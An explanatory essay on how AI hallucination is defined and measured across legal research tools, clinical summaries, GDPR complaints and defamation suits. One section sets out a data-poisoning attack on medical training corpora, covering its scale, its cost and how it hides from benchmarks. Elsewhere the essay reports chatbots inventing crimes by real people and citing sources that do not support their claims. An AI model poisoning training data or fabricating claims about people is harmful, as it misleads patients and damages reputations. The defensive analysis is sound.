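LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The claim can be true if it means only that every link leads to a real document, the first of the three conditions. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that condition. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It gave an opinion from a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, but a different judge wrote it. The search probably matched the word "judge" and the name "Luther", because the plaintiff was William Luther.

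Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the researchers, says misgrounded answers may be "even more pernicious than the outright invention of legal cases". A reader can expose an invented case by looking it up, but has to read and understand a real one to find that it does not support the claim.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppresses citations to cases that the company's citator has flagged. If so, the suppression makes the error harder to catch, because the reader gets the outdated rule without a link to the warning. Under the study's definitions, deleting an irrelevant citation from a correct answer changes its label from hallucinated to incomplete, so a vendor could lower its hallucination rate by citing less.

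### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was not meant for case law research, but did not cover the Westlaw tool. LawSites (2024), a legal technology blog, also found that the study had unfairly used a quotation from Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw's product management. Dahn had said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about the Westlaw tool.

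Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the tool hallucinated on about twice as many questions as the product the company had called unsuitable.

Responding for Thomson Reuters to the new results, Dahn wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. Magesh and colleagues agree that their rate is not an estimate for everyday use. They chose hard questions to test vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and only the vendors know what customers ask. A tool could well be 90 percent accurate on common questions and 42 percent accurate on these, but outsiders cannot check the higher figure because Dahn's response did not include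 the company's questions.

Dahn's earlier remark that hallucinations were "nearly zero" was about invented cases and statutes, while the later figure of 90 percent accuracy covers inaccuracies of any kind, so both claims can be true. Another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which is broader than invented cases and statutes but narrower than inaccuracies of any kind.

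LexisNexis objected to the definition through its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, who told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. Pfeifer added that a missing link is a warning to users that the company could not validate a citation, and that a newer version of the tool had come out in late April 2024. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not apply to the newer version. A LexisNexis blog post presented the study as evidence of the company's lead over Thomson Reuters and described the company's promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

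The narrower definition is legitimate if customers understand it, and a working link makes an answer easier to check. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will probably expect the cited case to support the sentence before it. Even Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge officer who had criticised the study's choice of product, said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the vendors had over-promised.

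### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most prominent later comparison of legal products is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It compared three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to 200 questions without knowing who or what had produced them. The lawyers who answered the questions scored 69 percent overall, and the four products scored between 74 and 78 percent. ChatGPT scored 80 percent on accuracy, the same as the legal tools' average, but the legal tools scored 6 points higher on their sources.

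These percentages are shares of available points, so an accuracy score of 80 percent does not mean that 20 percent of the answers were hallucinated. Accuracy counts for half the total, sources for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent. A correct, well-presented answer about same-sex marriage would lose every point for sources and score 60 percent whether it cited only *Miranda* or nothing at all. Magesh and colleagues call the first answer hallucinated and the second incomplete. An answer that cites a superseded law can still get two of the three points for sources. Answers also lose points for omissions, which lowered the lawyers' scores because they tended to write short answers.

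Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. At least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and those with poor scores have the most reason to do so. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

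University researchers have studied retrieval in systems they can inspect. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models, on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a national civil code in French. The researchers split the answers into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. A stricter measure counted only contradictions.

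On GDPR questions, the system with the lowest share of hallucinated claims used GPT-5 and made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5 percent of its claims were hallucinated, but 20 percent of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. When GPT-5 used the other search method, 36 percent of its answers contained at least one, but only 5 percent did by the strict measure, which counts only contradicted claims. Most of this second system's hallucinated claims were therefore unsupported rather than contradicted, and some may have been true.

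However, the two measures may not use the same comparison. For several systems, the strict rate is higher than the ordinary rate, which should be impossible if contradicted claims are a subset of all hallucinated claims.

Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested models on writing legal documents rather than answering questions. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts, modelled on filings in which courts had found invented citations, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

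The paper describes these rates as a conservative lower bound, because a citation to a real case counts as correct even if the case does not support the point it is cited for. The newer models also produced more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to check. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

| Test | What counts as an error | Denominator |
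|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues, main test | An answer that differs from the database record | All queries |
| Magesh and colleagues | A false statement, or a source that does not support the answer | All questions |
| Vals AI | Mistakes, omissions, and weak or missing sources, each costing points | Available points |
| Das and colleagues | A claim that the evidence contradicts or does not support | Claims, or answers |
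| Liu, Stammbach and Henderson | A citation to a nonexistent case, or with the wrong name | Citations |

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases after it

Invented citations became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal district court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's reason, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Appeals courts in New York and California have since repeated the judgment's description of such filings as "an abuse of the adversary system."

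*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata*. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor, counted 2,184 decisions in the database on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Most involve people who represent themselves. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October.

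Such counts cannot measure how often lawyers or litigants file invented material. They leave out filings that nobody checked, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Growth in the total also partly reflects late discovery. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports 2,203 court matters, including 1,264 from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025.

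Specialised tools have not prevented the problem. In October 2026, according to the same paper, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

Courts generally fault the filing of invented citations and the failure to check them, whatever software was involved. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted checking too little but said that no generative AI had written that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) recounts that the court did not determine where the citations came from. The court struck them and the arguments that depended on them, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI. A commercial tracker of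 AI incidents still listed the case, with generative AI as the system involved.

Courts apply a factual standard to citations, asking whether the authority exists and says what the filing claims. The contents of a training corpus are irrelevant, even if an invented citation has since spread into one.

New and proposed rules for lawyers take the same approach but differ in how much they clearly cover. Florida requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name, volume and page are correct. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. That wording more clearly covers a false account of a real case. The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers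 verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

### Real cases, falsely described

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on November 13, 2026. A lawyer in the case removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but kept the false legal propositions. A search for nonexistent cases would not catch this kind of error.

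Suppose a brief contains 20 citations. One cites an invented case, and four misdescribe real cases. A program that only checks whether each case exists would report an error rate of 5 percent. A lawyer who also checked each description against the case would find an error rate of 25 percent. If the author then deleted the invented case, the program would report no errors in the remaining 19 citations.

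Charlotin's database covers both faults and labels them separately. For a Maryland case from January 2026, Charlotin records one fabricated case, one fabricated exhibit or submission, and four misrepresented ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide citation errors more finely, into five types that they found in court records:

- The case does not exist.
- The name and the reference belong to different cases.
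- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation does not appear in the case.
- The case does not support the claim.

In one example of the last type, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a rule about what someone suing for defamation must prove. The decision contains no such rule.

The researchers then tested whether AI can find these errors. They planted mistakes in excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written any of the text, and added the 300 holdings from the earlier experiment. GPT-5 with search tools reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It found 83 percent of the misdescribed cases and 95 percent of the altered quotations, but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers.

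Overall it found 84 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right, was 55 percent. Together these figures imply that only about 41 percent of its alarms were right. A few of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes that lawyers had made before such tools existed.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test should check whether the cited authority permits the claim in the relevant court, at the relevant date and stage of the case. This would cover *Miranda*, *Lopez* and *Blackwell* as well as invented cases. The evaluator would have to do much more work and would need the full text and later history of each case. People without a lawyer, who account for most of the recorded incidents, usually don't subscribe to the commercial databases that provide this.

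## Medicine, personal data and defamation

In legal research, a model's output is checked against the law in force. In medicine, the reference depends on the task. A summary of a patient's history should match the patient's record, while advice on treatment should match current evidence. Whether a claim about a real person is true matters under both European data protection law and defamation law.

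### Summaries of a patient's record

*CuraView* (2026) describes a system that checks hospital discharge summaries, sentence by sentence, for seven types of hallucination. It judges every type against the patient's record, not against general medical knowledge. A summary that gives a different dose from the one in the record therefore contains a hallucination, even if doctors often prescribe that dose.

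The stated reason for a treatment can be wrong in the same way. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), an AI summary of a simulated record described a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". A clinician who read the full record found that the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. Worsening control is a common reason for raising a dose, so training on a large medical corpus would make the invented reason probable.

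Neither standard suits this task on its own. A patient's record is private and should not be in the training corpus, so an evaluator who checked only the corpus would count almost every correct detail about the patient as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues avoid this by also accepting details that the input supports.

The factual standard fails when the record is wrong. If a record lists a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, a summary that states "no known allergies" is true, but it hides the entry from the next doctor, who then has no reason to correct it. "The record lists a penicillin allergy" is true and faithful to the record, and a model with evidence against the entry can add a separate comment. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) likewise treats the original doctor's note as the ground truth.

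Repeating a false claim from a supplied text can be a fault when the user wants advice. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) reports that researchers sent more than a million prompts to nine models and found that the models can repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes. A summary should report such a claim as part of the note, but a recommendation should not rely on it.

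### How much a summary may infer

Evaluators who agree on the reference can still disagree about what follows from it. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested this at the company Augnito in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They used a language model to write clinical notes from 100 anonymised conversations between doctors and patients, then measured hallucination in them in three ways. One AI judge flagged every claim that nobody had explicitly stated in the conversation. A second judge, using a medical knowledge base, also accepted medical synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences. Human annotators made the third measurement.

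The mean hallucination rate was 35.2 percent with the literal judge, 9.1 percent with the second judge and 10.4 percent with the human annotators. Some of the literal judge's flags were plainly wrong. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. It also flagged a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease that the doctor had not named, although the patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen daily for six months.

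The second judge's leniency is harder to defend in other cases. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation includes no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist, though the doctor never mentioned a referral. The referral may be good medicine, but a later reader would take it for the doctor's own plan. The judge checked the plan against medical knowledge instead of the record of the consultation.

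The sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The note gives his age as 54, which the conversation doesn't mention, though his chart might confirm it. Similar average rates do not show that the second judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

### Advice based on current guidelines

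Medical advice that was once correct can become outdated. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied answers about four European heart guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. They prepared 160 questions, 100 about patients from published case reports and 60 about facts such as treatment thresholds. A practising internist reviewed all of them.

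GPT-5.4 answered without seeing the guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim that the smaller model flagged as contradicting those passages. The researchers repeated the process three times with each of four search methods, which produced 1,920 final answers.

A claim counted as a true hallucination only if it contradicted the guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 initial flags, some of which concerned the same claim:

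- 284 were true hallucinations.
- 235 were mistakes by the checking model.
- 50 concerned claims that were correct according to another source.
- 37 concerned claims that followed a different version of a guideline.

The last group can include supported falsehoods, since a superseded guideline is wrong as current advice. Masimov and colleagues don't count these claims as hallucinations, and someone using the corpus standard wouldn't either. But they include three version mismatches in their count of genuine errors left in the final answers. Counting all 37 claims in the group as hallucinations would raise the confirmed share of flags from 47 to 53 percent.

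After correction, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7 percent) contained a real error that the checking model still flagged. The true share is probably much higher, because the checking model also accepted some false claims. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. Because the sample was small, the number could be anywhere from 95 to 963.

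Many of the errors were small changes to real advice. One answer gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline gives 170, and another turned advice that doctors "should consider" a treatment into a firm recommendation. Rewriting the answers to correct them introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final versions.

### Why the medical rates are not comparable

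*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes. They counted 1.47 percent as hallucinated, meaning the sentences had no basis in the original data, and judged 44 percent of those serious enough to affect care. This study measured something different from the one that found a similar rate, 1.7 percent, for cardiology answers.

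| Study | Reference | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vachhani and colleagues, literal judge | Conversation | Claims in a note, averaged over notes | 35.2% |
| Vachhani and colleagues, second judge | Conversation and reasonable inference | Claims in a note, averaged over notes | 9.1% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Original clinical data | Sentences | 1.47% |
| Masimov and colleagues, after correction | Cardiology guidelines | Final answers | 1.7% |

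Hallucination rates can differ widely just because one is measured per sentence and another per document. If 1.47 percent of sentences are hallucinated and the errors are independent, about 36 percent of 30-sentence notes will contain at least one. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) found hallucinations in 685 of 1,876 diagnostic responses from older models, also about 36 percent. A reader who saw only "1.47 percent" and "36 percent" might conclude that one system was 25 times worse.

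*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) combines two standards by including both outdated medical facts and distortions of supplied text among its seven types of hallucination. A summary of an old treatment plan could therefore count as a hallucination either for repeating the plan faithfully or for updating it without saying so.

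### Medical falsehoods planted in training data

The corpus standard works worst in medicine when someone has deliberately corrupted the training corpus. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack using The Pile, a public training corpus. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics.

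The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation. They used this misinformation to replace 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields, then trained models on the altered copies of the corpus. The models became more likely to produce misinformation on the targeted topics and harmful content on other medical subjects. When the researchers reduced the false material to 0.001 percent of the training data, more than 7 percent of the answers still contained incorrect information. Presumably some of those errors would have occurred without the attack.

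For a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers estimated that such an attack would take 40,000 false articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. An attacker can hide the text in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but software that collects training data could. NYU Langone, where the study's senior researcher works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

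If a model repeats that study's conclusion, the claim passes the corpus standard if one supporting document is enough. Requiring most documents to agree would reject many planted claims, but an attacker could write most of the documents on a rare disease. Trusting only medical journals would not fully solve the problem, because even the research database PubMed contains outdated treatments, as TechSpot points out.

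The planted claims fail the factual standard, but someone has to check them to find out. The altered models did about as well as unaltered ones on five standard medical benchmarks, which mark answers right or wrong. A benchmark can miss a planted falsehood that none of its questions cover. Comparing the models' output with a database of established medical relationships worked better, detecting 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation.

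### The accuracy principle in data protection law

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires an organisation that processes personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Data that contains an error is inaccurate regardless of where the error came from.

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has used this principle in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, over inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's output and the difficulty of accessing the data. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the complaint moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and was still pending in late 2025.

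In the second complaint, noyb (2025) represents Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were fictitious, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

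If nothing in the training corpus gave Holmen's home town or mentioned his sons, those correct details were unsupported truths. They are accurate under the GDPR, but they made the answer more harmful by making him recognisable to readers.

OpenAI warns users that output may not always be accurate. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy principle. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output about Holmen, adjust the model and stop processing his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the chatbot had since gained web search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer produces this story about Holmen. Search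 doesn't correct the existing conversation, though it may well be a reasonable step for future answers.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) report that Ireland's regulator was handling this complaint too in October 2026. They also ask whether an invented statement about someone is personal data at all, and suggest that the answer depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. They define hallucinations as new false information, which excludes false information reproduced from the training data. On that definition, a model that copied a false newspaper story about Holmen would not be hallucinating, but the story would still be inaccurate.

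No regulator has established how the accuracy principle applies to such output. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations involving ChatGPT, and a court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the decision was based almost entirely on a procedural point. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) uses the phrase "One Fine, Zero Survivors" to sum up European enforcement against generative AI.

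### False statements in defamation law

Defamation law concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation. Suppose a chatbot says that a builder was convicted of fraud. If he was, the statement is generally not defamatory, even if the model guessed it. If he wasn't, he may lose customers whether the model invented the conviction or learned the claim from a malicious website. People who repeat a defamatory statement are generally liable too, so having a source is not in itself a defence.

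But a false statement is not enough to win a defamation case. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, to embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

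According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI initially argued that Riehl could not have understood ChatGPT's output as defamatory, that the output was not a publication, and that Walters was a public figure who could not show actual malice. In American law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding the risk that it is. The court allowed the case to continue at first, but on May 19, 2025 it ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

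The court gave three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) cites ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. On the other two, Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, reports that the court accepted its arguments that the company had acted with neither actual malice nor negligence and that Walters could not recover damages. The output was a hallucination under the factual standard, but OpenAI was not liable for it.

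That ruling came from a state trial court, so it does not bind other courts. Google has since failed to end two American cases at an early stage:

- The activist Robby Starbuck is suing over statements by Google's AI tools. Google lost its attempt to escape the case on July 24, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
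- James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, and Google had not responded in the court record by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

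Both cases raise the question of what Google knew. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice, under which the chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker". A chatbot's statement about its developer can be a hallucination too, so a court would need other evidence of what the company knew. Keene alleges that false statements continued for more than a year after they first appeared, and long after he had told Google about them. If proved, this would be more direct evidence of Google's knowledge. Neither plaintiff has yet proved his allegations.

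Keene's complaint also alleges that an AI Overview contained a misgrounded claim, that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article did not contain that information. Google could have compared the summary with the article, so the alleged mismatch is relevant to fault as well as accuracy. The training corpus or a retrieved document can thus be evidence of how careful a company was, even though neither determines whether the statement is false.

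A Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams, as *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported in June. Google contests the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). By late October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, which weakens the defence that a search company only points to what others have written.

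*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) discusses those rulings and explains how accurate documents can lead to a false statement. If one page reports that Ana Torres opened a clinic in Lima, and another reports that a different Ana Torres went to prison for fraud, an answer that merges the two would accuse the first woman of the second one's crime. A text search would find support for each half of the answer, so an evaluator using either standard has to establish which person each document describes.

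### Differences from legal research

A superseded guideline can mislead a doctor much as an overruled case can mislead a lawyer. But medicine has no equivalent of a supreme court to settle disagreements between current guidelines, and a new clinical trial can undermine a recommendation long before anyone revises the guideline. The patient's record is the reference for judging a clinical summary even when the record is wrong, whereas a lawyer who relies on a court record's mistake about the law is still wrong.

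Claims about private people are harder to check than claims about court cases. A court can look up an invented citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but usually no public document confirms that an ordinary person has never committed murder. An evaluator who searched the web for the story about Holmen might have found nothing that contradicted it. Under a rule that marks uncheckable claims "unknown", the most damaging claims in the answer would then not have counted as hallucinations.

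The people harmed may also be unable to correct the error. A lawyer can check a citation before filing it, but the subject of a false biography may never learn that someone has read it. A warning about inaccuracy can protect someone's reputation if the reader disbelieves the output, as Riehl did. It does much less to protect a patient whose doctor has to act on a summary without time to read the whole record.
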